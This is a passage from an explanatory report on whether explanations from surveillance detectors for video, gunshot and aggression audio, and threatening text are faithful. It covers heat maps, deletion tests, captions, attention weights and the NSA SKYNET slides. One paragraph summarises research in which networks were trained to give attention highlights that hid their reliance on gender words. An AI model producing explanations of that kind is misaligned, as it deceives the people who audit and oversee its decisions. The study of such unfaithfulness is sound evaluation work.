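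The colours can also mislead. Asres and colleagues use Grad-ECLIP, a related method for networks that match pictures with text. It scales each map to run from the coldest colour at its lowest value to the hottest at its highest, so a frame with almost no evidence can show as vivid a patch as a frame with a clear weapon. They correct this by setting values below a minimum to zero before scaling. An operator who sees a red patch would need to know whether the software makes this correction.

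In *A systematic benchmarking of XAI methods for weapon recognition for video surveillance*, AlSuwaidi, Kurugollu and colleagues (2026) compared Grad-CAM with two related methods, Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM, using a classifier that extracts features from single frames and then tracks how they change over time. They rated Grad-CAM++ best for "computability and interpretability". This rating is useful for choosing a display, but a map that people find easy to interpret may still be unfaithful to how the classifier reached its result.

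Eigen-CAM displays the strongest common pattern in the feature maps without using the class score, so it would produce the same heatmap for "weapon" as for "no weapon". It may therefore outline a gun neatly even if the gun had no effect on the score. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ both use the score, but they differ in the third step, where Grad-CAM++ gives some cells more influence than others. This helps when an object appears more than once.

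Many anomaly detectors process a few hundred numbers instead of pixels. A separate network, the encoder, computes these numbers from the footage. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev argue that Grad-CAM is of limited use for such detectors because it picks up correlations with places in the picture and does not measure how much the detector's score depends on the content.

### Sanity checks and deletion tests

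Adebayo and colleagues showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that a heat map can look sensible without depending on the trained network. They replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and redrew the maps. A network with random weights cannot recognise anything, so a map that explains the trained network's score should change a great deal. They also trained networks on shuffled labels and compared the maps with those of properly trained networks.

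Grad-CAM passed these checks, but Guided Backpropagation, which was popular for its crisp outlines, failed them. Its maps changed little when the weights in the upper layers were randomized, and they resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which draws outlines without a trained network.

Failing the checks is good evidence against a method, but a method that passes can still produce an unfaithful map. Grad-CAM would pass on the petrol-station detector, because randomising the detector's weights would change its map too. The checks test whether a map depends on the network's weights, not whether the highlighted region caused the score.

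A deletion test is a more direct way to find what caused a detector's score. Suppose a tester covers a pistol with a black rectangle and the score falls from 0.9 to 0.3. The score may have depended on the pistol. But if the detector's training footage contained no black rectangles, the score may also have fallen because the picture no longer resembles that footage. An unnatural input can also raise the score, which makes an important region look unimportant.

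Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, which also removes the highlighted regions from the training pictures, retrains the network and measures how much accuracy it loses. The retrained network is then familiar with blanked regions. Rong and colleagues found, as D'Amicantonio and Bondarev describe, that the shape of the deleted area can still reveal the answer, as when a pistol-shaped hole shows that there was a pistol. ROAD, the method Rong and colleagues proposed, fills the hole with estimated values and does not retrain the network. However, ROAR tests a new network instead of the one in use, and ROAD's results depend on how the holes are filled.

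Another safeguard is to compare the effect with that of deleting an equal amount at random. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev did this with the numbers that an encoder passes to six detectors. Deleting the 10% with the largest values lowered the detectors' AUC by between 3.50 and 15.37 points on UCF-Crime, Sultani and colleagues' collection of surveillance videos. Deleting a random 10% changed AUC by less than one point. The choice of what to delete clearly matters, but the comparison is not quite fair because removing the largest values also disturbs the input more.

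### Captions that play no part in the score

Written explanations are more specific than a coloured patch. A vision-language model, which takes images and produces text, can produce a description such as "a man took a bag from a table". But in many systems, separate parts of the software compute the score and write the caption, and the caption has no effect on the score.

The system that Asres and colleagues built separates detection from explanation. A small detector scores the video, and the explanation tools start only if the score passes a threshold. One tool compares the frames with stored descriptions of event types and picks the best match. Another draws a heat map for that type, and a vision-language model writes a description. Asres and colleagues chose this order because vision-language models need too much computation to run on every stream, and to keep those models' biases out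 of the detection.

These are good practical reasons, but the resulting heat map explains why a frame matched the words for an event type, not why the detector raised the alert. Mistakes also carry over from one tool to the next. When the tool that picks the event type labels a fight as "explosion", the heat map shows the part of the frame that best matches "explosion". On XD-Violence, a collection of violent and ordinary clips, that tool reached an F1 score of 0.569 to 0.689, depending on the version. F1 combines the share of given labels that are correct with the share of real cases found, and 1 is perfect.

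Asres and colleagues compare their heat maps with boxes that mark the weapons in test footage, and their descriptions with reference texts. Good results show that an explanation fits the scene, but not that it is faithful to how the detector reached its decision.

The separation does offer the analyst one benefit, a way to check the detector's alerts. The vision-language model also reports whether the video shows an anomaly and of what type, and Asres and colleagues suggest using this to spot inconsistencies. If the detector raises an alert for a weapon and the model reports no anomaly, the analyst has a reason to look more closely. Agreement gives the analyst a second assessment, but of the same footage.

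D'Amicantonio and Bondarev looked for the same separation in Holmes-VAU, a research system that gives both anomaly scores and written explanations. They ran each video with its normal prompt and again with a counterfactual prompt that asked what anomalies would occur without some element of the scene. The test covered only three videos, all from the system's own public examples.

- In a robbery video, the prompt told the system to ignore one person. The explanation changed but still mentioned that person, and the scores were almost identical.
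- In an earthquake video, the original explanation reported a car accident. With the earthquake excluded, the system described a normal street. The scores stayed below 0.2 throughout in both runs.
- In a video of a violent wind, the system named a tornado in both runs, although the new prompt had excluded the wind. The scores again hardly changed.

The explanation changed in two of the three videos, but the score did not change noticeably in any of them. This supports the claim that the text and the score are calculated separately. It does not prove that the original explanations were unfaithful. The footage was the same in both runs, so a detector that scores only the footage should give the same score whatever the prompt. An explanation of the robbery could still happen to identify what the score depended on.

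The earthquake video is more troubling for an analyst because the system described a car accident that its own score did not reflect. Anyone who read only the text would have thought the detector had found an accident.

### An audit that removes actions and outcomes

D'Amicantonio and Bondarev changed the content of the input to find out what a detector's score depends on. Their method alters the numbers the detector receives from the encoder and leaves the detector unchanged.

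A vision-language model lists the agents, their actions and the visible outcomes in each training video, sampled at one frame per second. Its instructions forbid words such as "robbery", so it must describe physical events. A typical chain would be "person", "hits person", "person lying on ground". A smaller network learns to predict such a graph of linked items from the encoder's output, so the audit doesn't need the vision-language model at test time.

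Next, a generator adds noise to the encoder's numbers and reconstructs them with the graph as a guide. It does this once with the full graph and once with some items missing. The detector scores both versions, and the audit compares them:

effect of the missing items = AUC with the full graph − AUC with the items missing

A positive result means that the detector ranked frames less accurately without the items. Both versions went through the generator, so any drop in performance caused by reconstruction itself largely cancels out. That drop was small, at most 0.30 points for the six detectors that used features from CLIP, a widely used encoder trained on pictures and their captions.

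These are the results on UCF-Crime with CLIP features, in points of AUC. Negative losses are improvements.

| Detector | AUC on the original features | Loss without outcome chains | Loss without as many random items | Loss with content from other videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGFN | 83.66 | 6.78 | −1.45 | 37.49 |
| UR-DMU | 85.05 | 5.21 | −0.68 | 4.03 |
| RTFM | 85.45 | 6.77 | 0.86 | 16.48 |
| DSANet | 89.44 | 4.23 | −1.22 | 37.52 |
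| VadCLIP | 85.82 | 6.47 | 1.13 | 22.58 |
| GlanceVAD | 87.39 | 5.09 | 0.37 | 31.75 |

Removing the outcome chains (each outcome and the actions and agents that led to it) lowered every detector's AUC by 4.23 to 6.78 points. Removing the same number of random items changed AUC by between −1.45 and 1.13 points. Removing the chains lowered AUC more than removing random items for all six detectors, and the 95% confidence intervals for the difference all excluded zero, though VadCLIP's ran from 0.47 to 22.76.

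The random deletions moved the reconstructed numbers about as far from the full version as deleting outcome chains did. Tests that use a black rectangle lack this control. The control makes it unlikely that the detectors merely reacted to a disturbed input, and it is the best evidence here that their scores depend partly on what people do in the footage.

The much larger losses in the last column are harder to interpret because D'Amicantonio and Bondarev ran the controls for size and displacement only on the outcome chains. Content from other videos may have moved the numbers much further, which may explain some of the loss.

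They also showed that such an audit can easily create the effect it is meant to measure. In one variant, they trained the generator to make versions with and without outcome chains differ. Removing a single random item then lowered the detectors' scores by 9.91 points on average, compared with 15.18 for removing the whole set of outcome chains. The detectors were now reacting to strange numbers from the generator, much as a detector might react to a black rectangle.

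### What the audit leaves open

The successful version still relies on a similar training objective, which teaches the network that predicts the graph to represent an event video very differently once its outcome chains are missing. When D'Amicantonio and Bondarev trained the network without this objective, removing outcome chains lowered performance by 0.23 to 2.22 points and removing random items lowered it by 0.30 to 1.00, so they could no longer distinguish the two effects. They regard the objective as what makes the deletion precise. One possible objection is that the audit finds an effect only after training has made outcome chains stand out. The control for displacement answers much of this objection, but the audit would be more convincing if it gave the same result without the special training.

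The size of the effect also depends on how much noise is added before reconstruction. Removing outcome chains lowered the score by 0.36 to 1.09 points with less noise and by 10.79 to 19.41 points with more. The figure of 4 to 7 points therefore does not measure what share of a score comes from actions. The remaining 80 or so points of AUC do not come from the background either, because the reconstruction starts from the original numbers and keeps much of their content.

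The audit cannot measure background bias because the graph network was trained to treat a graph without the items outside the outcome chains as nearly unchanged. Removing those items had almost no measured effect on the detectors, but D'Amicantonio and Bondarev state that this result does not describe the detector. Liu and Ma's question therefore remains unanswered for these six detectors.

The outcome chains depend on the model that generated them. When three vision-language models described the same videos with the same instructions, their lists of agents, actions and outcomes agreed fairly well, but their links between these items did not. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between two models' links was 0.138 to 0.250 for the same video, barely higher than the 0.111 to 0.167 for different videos of the same type of event. Another model could therefore have produced different chains to remove.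 The chains also include ordinary events, such as a person opening a door, so not all the losses concern crimes.

The audit's main limit for an analyst is that it describes a detector over a whole dataset and cannot confirm a reason such as "handgun in right hand" for one alert. Removing a single item from the outcome chains changed AUC by at most 0.28 points and slightly improved the results of all six detectors.

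Single videos also gave erratic results. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev removed the item "man" from two scenes of one film and ran a detector of the kind Sultani and colleagues introduced. Average precision, which measures how well the scores rank the event frames within a clip, changed by less than 0.01 in one scene and fell from 0.600 to 0.399 in the other. In a clip from another film, where the event filled most of the footage, removing an item lowered the scores visibly but left the ranking almost unchanged.

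The audit is more useful to someone choosing a detector. The AUCs of UR-DMU and DSANet on the original features differed by less than 5 points, but when content from other videos replaced the original, UR-DMU lost about 4 points and DSANet lost more than 37. A buyer who compared only the original AUCs would miss this difference. The audit does not show which response is safer, but the difference is a reason to test both detectors on local footage.

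### Scores that depend on the explanation

Some designers make the score depend on the explanation. A concept bottleneck model first estimates named concepts, such as "gun visible" or "people running", and computes its score from those estimates alone. An analyst could set "gun visible" to zero and see how the score changes, without blanking out any part of the picture.

This shows which concepts the score depended on, but not what the estimate for each concept depended on. If most guns in the training footage appeared at shop counters, the estimate for "gun visible" may rise whenever a counter appears. The screen would then accurately show that the score depended on "gun visible", even though there was no gun.

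VERA, a system that Ye and colleagues published in 2025, learns questions for a vision-language model to answer about a video, and these questions help determine the score. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev name it as an exception to the usual separation between explanation and scoring. People can read the questions and object to bad ones, but they can't see how the model answers them.

*Live-E2T* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and bases the whole judgement on text. The system identifies people, objects, interactions and places in each frame and turns them into short, time-stamped descriptions. A language model then reasons through the descriptions step by step to decide whether there is a threat. The system is meant to take the setting into account, for example to distinguish a fight in a boxing ring from an assault in a park.

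Such a design allows a deletion test in which a tester removes the sentence about a man drawing a knife, runs the language model again and compares the verdicts. The shortened list is still an ordinary list, so the problem of the black rectangle hardly arises. The written reasoning needs a separate test, because it can leave out what led to the language model's verdict.

Errors can also occur before the language model starts reasoning. To save time and storage, Live-E2T compares each new description with earlier ones and merges those that are similar enough, keeping the most typical description of each group. "Man holds phone" and "man holds pistol" differ by only one word, so if the system merged them, the pistol could disappear from the list. The language model would then get the scene wrong even though its reasoning followed the list.

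Piehl and Ye (2026), in *LATERN*, link text and score in a more mechanical way. A vision-language model gives each segment a verdict of 0 or 1 and a short explanation. The system then counts certain words in the explanation:

evidence score = α × verdict + γ × number of cue words − δ × number of denial words

Cue words suggest an anomaly, denial words suggest its absence, and α, γ and δ are fixed weights. Suppose α is 0.6, γ and δ are both 0.1, and "fight" and "push" are cue words. The explanation "two boys fight and push each other as a joke" then gives a score of 0.2 with a verdict of 0, and 0.8 with a verdict of 1. The explanation does affect the score, but through individual words, so a joke can count as evidence of violence.

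After scoring the segments, LATERN groups the high scores into events and writes a second kind of text, an explanation of each event. These explanations are more readable than the short segment explanations, but changing them would not alter the evidence scores, which the system has already computed. A deletion test would therefore have to change the segment explanations.

Piehl and Ye want explanations that stay consistent over a whole event, since systems that treat each segment separately may describe the same fight in many different ways. Human-preference ratings, in which people pick the better of two explanations, can show whether such text is clearer, more consistent and closer to what the raters see in the video. Because raters judge only the text and the footage, their ratings cannot show whether the detector's score depended on the text.

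People may even rate an unfaithful explanation above a faithful one. If the petrol-station detector raises an alert because of the counter, most people will prefer "a man points a gun at the cashier" to "there is a counter under strip lighting", although only the second is faithful. Preference ratings also do not measure whether an explanation helps analysts catch false alerts, so testing that requires experiments with users.

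### Captions tied to people and objects

Other researchers try to make captions easier to check against the picture. Song and colleagues, who object to descriptions that could fit several people, built a test for this. Annotators marked the perpetrators and the victims or targets in eight video collections. Software then traced each one's outline through the video, and a vision-language model described their appearance and movements. This produced 3,445 captions, each linked to one person or object.

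Existing systems then produced their own captions and outlines. One measure compared their captions with the reference captions, and another measured how much their outlines overlapped with the reference outlines. A combined score, out of 100, was high only if both were good. The best system scored 17.16 on UCF-Crime. Its combined score was 23.37 for perpetrators and 4.13 for victims or targets. On one collection of pedestrian videos, it wrongly marked an average of 9.5 people or objects per video as part of the anomaly.

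The low scores are a reason not to trust a caption just because it is fluent, but they are not exact error rates. A vision-language model wrote the reference captions and another language model graded the answers, so some disagreements may reflect differences between models. The test also compares captions with the footage, without using a detector's score.

*CReLeRI* (Pérez, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a physical check to captions of this kind. The system tracks each person or object, describes what it does, and then estimates depth to check whether the things named in the description touch each other. It keeps only those that do and highlights the point of contact. For "man holds knife", an analyst would see the outlines of the man and the knife and the place where they meet.

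This can remove invented objects, but many threats involve no contact. If a man points a gun at a cashier across a counter, he touches the gun but not the cashier, so the filter could drop the victim from the description. The system also takes ten minutes to process a 15-second video and half an hour to process a one-minute video on ten high-end graphics processors. That may be fast enough for an investigator who reviews footage the next day, but not for an operator who has seconds to decide on an alert.

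## Tests of explanations for audio and text detectors

A reviewer who sees a box around a man's hand in a video can compare it with the rest of the picture. For an audio alert, the software has to turn the recording into a chart before it can mark anything, and few people can read the chart. Anyone can read a highlighted word in a text, but "kill" looks like such an obvious reason for an alert that few reviewers would ask whether the score depended on it.

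### How attribution marks a sound

Most audio detectors work on a spectrogram, a chart of a recording with time running from left to right and frequency from bottom to top. The software cuts the recording into short frames, calculates how much energy each frame has at each frequency, and shows high energy as bright points. A voice appears as a stack of horizontal bands, a hand clap as a thin vertical stripe, and a siren as a line that rises and falls.

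A spectrogram is a grid of numbers, so researchers can apply image attribution methods to it, such as Grad-CAM. Suppose the heat map marks a patch between 2,000 and 4,000 hertz, 1.3 seconds into the clip. If the map is faithful, the score depended on energy in that band at that moment, but the analyst still doesn't know what produced the energy. Unlike objects in a photograph, which hide what is behind them, sounds add together, so a shout, a bark and breaking glass can all contribute to the same patch.

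DAIS summarises a defence technique that marks changes in an audio stream as they happen, so that operators can get used to a new detector while it runs. The stated aim is to help them calibrate their trust, but the summary reports no measurements of trust or faithfulness. It puts the work at technology readiness level 3 to 4, roughly a laboratory proof of concept.

### Playing back the part that mattered

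Some explanations can be played as sound instead of shown on a chart. AudioLIME, a method from 2020, separates a recording into its sources, such as a voice and a drum, and scores each source by its influence on the classifier. The analyst can then listen to the most influential source, provided that the separation worked.

Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, used a different method, called L-MAC. They left a trained classifier unchanged and trained a second network, the decoder, to turn the classifier's internal values into a mask over the spectrogram. The mask keeps some points and removes the rest. The software then converts the kept part back into sound, using the phase (the fine timing of each wave) from the original recording.

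The decoder learns by reducing this quantity, given here in simplified form:

loss = a × (error on the kept part) − b × (error on the removed part) + c × (size of the mask)

The fixed weights a, b and c set the balance. "Error" means disagreement with the classifier's answer, not with the true label, so if the classifier mistakes a firework for a gunshot, the decoder has to find the part of the recording that led to "gunshot".

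Paissan and colleagues tested L-MAC on ESC-50, a collection of everyday sounds in 50 classes. In one test, they mixed the sounds with speech or white noise and compared L-MAC with Grad-CAM:

| Measure | Speech added: L-MAC | Speech added: Grad-CAM | White noise added: L-MAC | White noise added: Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average mask value (roughly the share kept) | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
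| Same answer from the kept part alone | 83% | 73% | 86% | 51% |
| Fall in score when the kept part is removed | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

Removing the entire spectrogram lowered the score by 0.35 with speech and 0.34 with white noise. L-MAC's small masks therefore contained nearly everything that supported the classifier's answer.

L-MAC's explanations scored about as well on faithfulness in white noise as in speech, but the classifier was right only 38.6% of the time in white noise, compared with 79.3% in speech. An analyst who took a clean, isolated sound as a sign that the classifier was right would often be misled.

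The comparison also favours L-MAC somewhat, because L-MAC is trained to optimise much the same things as the tests measure. Paissan and colleagues added two checks that are less affected by this problem. In ROAR, the retraining test, accuracy fell faster when they removed the points L-MAC had marked than when they removed points at random. When they randomised the classifier's weights, L-MAC's masks changed, while Grad-CAM's maps barely changed. Grad-CAM had passed this check on images, so a method that works well on images may fail on sound.

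Fifteen people also rated the explanations from 0 to 100. They knew which class the classifier had chosen and rated how well the extracted sound matched the part of the recording associated with that class. These ratings measure how plausible the explanations seem to listeners, not how faithfully they reflect the classifier's decision. *Tackling Interpretability in Audio Classification Networks with Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2023) had used the same question to evaluate an earlier method, Listen-to-Interpret, which builds its explanations from recurring sound patterns.

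Listeners can give higher ratings to less faithful explanations. On new mixtures of two sounds, they gave the basic version of L-MAC an average of 64.0 and a version tuned for better audio 67.2. The kept part alone led to the same answer in 81% of cases with the basic version and 74% with the tuned one. A vendor that chose between them by asking customers would therefore pick the less faithful version. *LMAC-TD* (Mancini and colleagues, 2025) tried to avoid this trade-off by having the decoder produce the sound wave directly, and reported clearer audio without a loss of faithfulness.

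### Why a gunshot has no fixed pattern

A listenable explanation of a gunshot alert would usually be a bang, and it is hard to tell what kind. When a gun fires, hot gas bursts from the barrel. The air pressure jumps almost instantly, drops below normal and recovers within a few milliseconds. A hammer blow also starts abruptly, but the object it strikes keeps ringing at its own frequencies, which appear on a spectrogram as horizontal lines after the vertical stripe of the impact. A firecracker is harder to distinguish from a gun because it also releases gas suddenly.

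These differences are clearest close to the source, because air absorbs high frequencies more than low ones. At 20 °C and 70% humidity, according to the international standard ISO 9613, absorption weakens a sound by about 5 decibels per kilometre at 1,000 hertz and about 77 at 8,000. Over 500 metres, the lower frequency loses 2.5 decibels and the higher one 38, so the top of the spectrogram goes dark and a sharp crack becomes a thud. A detector that relies on high frequencies may recognise a nearby shot for a good reason and miss the same shot from further away.

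Echoes change the frequencies in a recording of a gunshot as well as the number of bangs. If a reflection from a wall travels 34 centimetres further than the direct sound, it arrives one millisecond later. At 500 hertz, one millisecond is half a cycle, so the peaks of the reflection meet the troughs of the direct sound and the two partly cancel. The same happens at 1,500 and 2,500 hertz. The spectrogram then shows dark bands caused by the wall rather than the gun, and a heat map could highlight this pattern.

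Even without an echo, one shot can produce two bangs. A bullet travelling faster than sound creates a shock wave, which a microphone near its path picks up as a crack before the muzzle blast arrives. For a bullet at 800 metres per second and a microphone 100 metres downrange, the crack arrives after about 125 milliseconds and the blast after about 294. The gap of 169 milliseconds lies between the intervals that Calhoun and colleagues give for automatic and semi-automatic fire. The cadence that ShotSpotter's reviewers consider therefore depends on the microphone's position as well as on the weapon.

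A useful test would play or record the same known sounds at several distances and beside different walls, then check whether both the score and its explanation remain reliable. Tests on clean recordings cannot show how distance and walls affect them.

### A school aggression detector tested from outside

Outsiders can learn a lot about a detector without seeing its code. In 2019, the news organisation ProPublica bought a Louroe Digifact A microphone with software, made by the Dutch company Sound Intelligence, that is supposed to detect verbal aggression. According to a copy of ProPublica's main story in the AI Incident Database, hundreds of schools, hospitals, banks, shops and prisons used the detector, including more than 100 in the United States. The Daily Beast's *Schools’ Invasive Surveillance to Monitor Aggression Set Off by Coughing, Gilbert Gottfried* quotes Louroe's promise that guards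 could resolve a conflict "before it turns into physical violence".

Kao and Gillum describe in *Methodology* how Sound Intelligence's aggression detector works. Dozens of times a second, the software turns the sound into a set of features and gives it a score between 0 and 1. It raises an alarm when the score stays above a threshold for long enough. The company leaves out loudness because it depends on how far away the speaker is. Users can change the thresholds, but not which sounds the trained classifier associates with aggression.

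Kao and Gillum recorded 40 students aged 15 to 18 at two high schools and rewired the device so they could feed it recordings. During about two hours of group activities such as the drawing game Pictionary, they observed no aggression, real or acted. The device triggered 565 times, or about once every 13 seconds. Screams and shouts set it off 402 times, loud discussion 75 times, laughter 43 times and cheering 42 times. Kao and Gillum caution that this rate does not represent the false alarm rate in daily operation, but they consider such group sessions common in schools.

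The researchers also recorded pairs of students acting out fear and anger, singing, and trying to scream aggressively. Listeners then judged which screams and shouts sounded convincingly aggressive.

| Sound | Triggered | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scream or shout judged aggressive | 30 | 65 | 46% |
| Scream or shout judged not aggressive | 17 | 50 | 34% |
| Cough | 4 | 11 | 36% |
| Laughter | 16 | 54 | 30% |
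| Singing | 3 | 16 | 19% |

The device was about 1.4 times as likely to sound an alarm for an aggressive scream as for the other kind (46% against 34%). If one scream in ten at a school were aggressive, an alarm would raise the probability of aggression from 10% to only about 13%. The samples are small and the aggression was acted, so real screams might give a better result. The device would still have to do far better before a guard could learn much from an alarm about a scream out of sight.

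Kao and Gillum compared the spectrograms of sounds that did and did not trigger the detector. Sounds that triggered it tended to have a higher pitch, more energy at high frequencies relative to low ones, and a blurring of the clear bands of a normal voice into something closer to noise. A strained or rough voice has these features, but so do many laughs and coughs. Normal speech also triggered the detector 27 times. Every speaking voice that triggered it in the pair tests belonged to a female student, and two girls set it off regularly.

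Some very high, distorted shrieks did not fit the pattern and scored zero for most of their length. Sound Intelligence suggested that the device may not process the highest frequencies, and that the shrieks may resemble crying babies, which the company had labelled as not aggressive in its training data. A label chosen to prevent false alarms from crying babies may therefore have made the detector miss a scream for help. Highlighting parts of a spectrogram would not reveal such a cause, because it lies in the training labels.

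The test identified patterns in the detector's responses but did not isolate their causes. Kao and Gillum chose five measurements of pitch and tone that do not exactly match the detector's own features, and higher-pitched voices in their recordings often shared other features. A deletion test would change only the pitch or only the roughness of one recording and play it again, showing more directly which of the two the score depended on.

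When a student coughed, the screen showed "StressedVoice detected". As an explanation, that label is closer to what the probe found than the word "aggression" in the sales material, but a strained voice is weak evidence that a fight is coming. Sound Intelligence acknowledged that the detector is imperfect but called it a valuable early warning system when customers calibrate it and test it in real conditions. Futurism's *Scream and Shout* reports that the microphones record everything and let administrators replay it, so a guard can check an alarm afterwards. But replaying coughs all day takes up staff time, and customers who lower the sensitivity to avoid it will miss more genuine screams.

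### What word highlights measure

A text detector can usually explain a score by colouring the words in the message that supposedly raised it. The colours may come from quite different calculations.

Some displays use attention weights. In a network with attention, the internal representation of each word is a weighted average of information from other words, and the weights add up to 1. The display colours a word more strongly if it received more weight. The network already computes these weights, so showing them takes almost no extra computation.

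LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, uses only the network's inputs and outputs. It makes many copies of the message with random words deleted, runs the network on each copy, and fits the scores with a simple formula that gives every word a positive or negative weight. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit. The weights are valid only for that message and close variants of it, and they can change from run to run because the deletions are random.

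SHAP, published by Lundberg and Lee in 2017, divides the score among the words according to a rule from game theory. It adds the words in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the score. Take a message with two relevant words, "kill" and "Macbeth", and suppose the detector gives these scores:

- neither word: 0.1
- "kill" alone: 0.7
- "Macbeth" alone: 0.1
- both words: 0.3

"Kill" adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes after "Macbeth", an average of 0.4. "Macbeth" adds nothing if it comes first and −0.4 if it comes second, an average of −0.2. The two averages sum to 0.2, which is the rise from 0.1 to 0.3. An analyst who saw only the positive highlight on "kill" would miss that the context word "Macbeth" had partly offset it. With more than a few words there are too many orders to try, so the software samples or approximates them.

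To compare such highlights, DeYoung and colleagues (2020), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures. If f(x) is the detector's score for a message x, then:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(highlighted words alone)

A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the highlighted words should sharply lower the score. Its sufficiency should be close to zero, because those words alone should produce nearly the same score. Suppose a message scores 0.9, falls to 0.2 without the word "shoot", and "shoot" on its own scores 0.6. Comprehensiveness is 0.7 and sufficiency is 0.3, so the detector relied heavily on the word but also used something else. Paissan and colleagues took similar measurements for audio by removing the marked part of the sound or keeping only that part.

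These measures need careful interpretation. Highlighting the whole message gives a perfect sufficiency score of zero, and the comprehensiveness test then deletes the whole message, so only highlights of similar length can be compared fairly. Comprehensiveness can also miss words that affect the score. If a message contains both "shoot" and "gun" and either is enough for a high score, deleting one changes nothing, so its comprehensiveness is zero even though the detector responds to it. Deletion also leaves broken sentences of a kind that may not have been in the detector's training data, much like the black rectangles in video tests. It can even reverse the meaning of a message. Without the word "not", "I will not hurt anyone" becomes a threat, so the score may rise for a sensible reason.

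### The dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, questioned whether attention weights explain a network's output just because the network uses them. They found that the weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance. They could also replace the weights for a given text with very different ones and get nearly the same output. If a threat detector gives the same score whether its attention is mostly on "bomb" or on "Tuesday", highlighting "bomb" does little to explain the score.

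Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the replacement weights were artificial. They argued that training had shaped the original weights together with the rest of the network, so constructing other weights for a single text doesn't make the originals meaningless. They trained whole networks to use different attention and found this harder than swapping weights afterwards. When they gave the weights to a simpler network as a guide to which words mattered, the original weights helped more than the artificial ones. On some tasks, however, networks did about as well when every word received the same weight, so attention could hardly explain the results on those tasks.

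The two sides partly used different standards. Jain and Wallace asked whether the weights identify the reason for an output, while Wiegreffe and Pinter defended them as a possible explanation that may still carry useful information. An analyst who has to justify sending police to a pupil's home needs the stricter standard, but the weaker one may be enough for a researcher looking for ideas about what a network has learned.

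In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to place very little attention on certain words, such as gender pronouns, while still relying on those words for their answers. People who saw highlights based on the attention weights were misled about whether the network used gender. Something similar could happen without a vendor intending it, because information from one word can spread to its neighbours in the early layers of a network, and a later layer can then get it from those neighbours.

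Research on large language models gives another reason for caution about attention weights. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that models of many sizes and training set-ups place a large share of attention on the first token of a text (a token is a word or part of one), even when it carries little meaning. They conclude that the first token absorbs attention that is not needed elsewhere. A display of raw weights could therefore highlight the "Hi" at the start of a message most strongly. If the vendor hides the first token, the highlights become more plausible but no more faithful. Attention can still suggest words to test, and measuring comprehensiveness would show whether the score depended on them.

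### A faithful reason for a false alert

None of these doubts arise if the detector is a simple formula. Imagine a school system that scores a pupil's writing like this:

score = −4 + 0.8 × (violent terms in 24 hours) + 1.2 if sent between midnight and 5 a.m.

The system converts the score s into a probability with the usual logistic formula, 1 / (1 + e^−s), and sends an alert if the probability is above 0.5. A pupil uploads a document with four violent terms at 1:40 a.m. The score is −4 + 3.2 + 1.2 = 0.4, the probability is 0.60, and the counsellor receives an alert with two reasons, "four violent terms" and "sent at 1:40 a.m." The same document uploaded at noon would have scored −0.8, with a probability of 0.31, and the system would not have sent an alert.

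The two reasons are exactly what the model used, so sufficiency is zero. Removing both lowers the score to −4 and the probability to 0.02, which gives a comprehensiveness of 0.58. By the tests in this section, the explanation is as good as it can be, even though the document is only an essay on *Macbeth* that the pupil finished late.

A counsellor can settle the matter by reading the essay for a minute, but not from the count and the hour. The count and the hour can also mislead a careful counsellor. Someone who sees "60%" and then treats the middle of the night as further evidence counts the hour twice, because the formula has already added 1.2 for it. Without the hour, the figure would be 31%.

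The formula's transparency does help the school question the design. One night-time upload counts as much as one and a half violent terms, and anyone can ask for the evidence behind that weight. The school would need to know how many pupils who uploaded documents at night had made a real threat and how many were doing homework. It would also need to check a sample of documents that did not trigger an alert, because a threat sent at noon with none of the listed terms scores −4 and would be missed.

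### SKYNET and the habits of couriers

Frequency and timing can also describe a person's habits over months. *SKYNET* (2012), a set of leaked slides from the US National Security Agency, describes a search of the phone records of about 55 million SIM and phone identities in Pakistan for couriers of al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The classifier scored people, or at least their phones, on whether they behaved like known couriers, so a high score did not mean that anyone had carried a message on a given day.

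The classifier used 80 features of calls and travel. A second set of slides, which The Intercept (2015) also published under the title *SKYNET*, lists signs analysts could look for: phones used rarely or only for incoming calls, frequent swaps of SIM cards or handsets, phones often switched off, repeated visits to certain places, and travel on particular days of the week. Each can have an ordinary cause. A trader may visit the same market every Thursday, and a person short of money may wait for others to call.

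According to the slides, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, missed half of the known couriers and wrongly flagged 0.18% of other phones. When the NSA added training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", the false alarm rate fell to 0.008%.

But the first figure rested on seven known pairs of phone number and SIM identity. The NSA held out each pair in turn, trained the classifier on the other six and checked whether it could find the held-out pair. With seven cases, the closest possible results to a 50% miss rate are three misses or four. If the classifier found four of the seven, the 95% confidence interval for the share it would find in general runs from about 18% to 90%. It is also unclear from the slides whether the seven pairs belonged to seven people. If one courier used two of them, the classifier had already been trained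 on that courier's habits when it was tested on either pair.

The false alarm rate depended on the same few cases. The threshold had to lie near the score of the middle courier, so one unusual courier could shift it a long way. To measure the rate, the NSA compared the couriers with 100,000 random phones, which it assumed did not belong to couriers. A rate of 0.18% means that about 180 of those phones scored above the threshold, and 0.008% means about 8. If a few of the random phones did belong to couriers, the true false alarm rate was lower than the one in the slides.

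Even a low false-positive rate wrongly flags many people in a large population. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculates that a rate of 0.18% would wrongly flag about 99,000 people out of 55 million. A rate of 0.008% would still wrongly flag 4,400. If the records included 100 real couriers and the classifier found half of them, only about 1% of the people flagged at the lower rate would be couriers.

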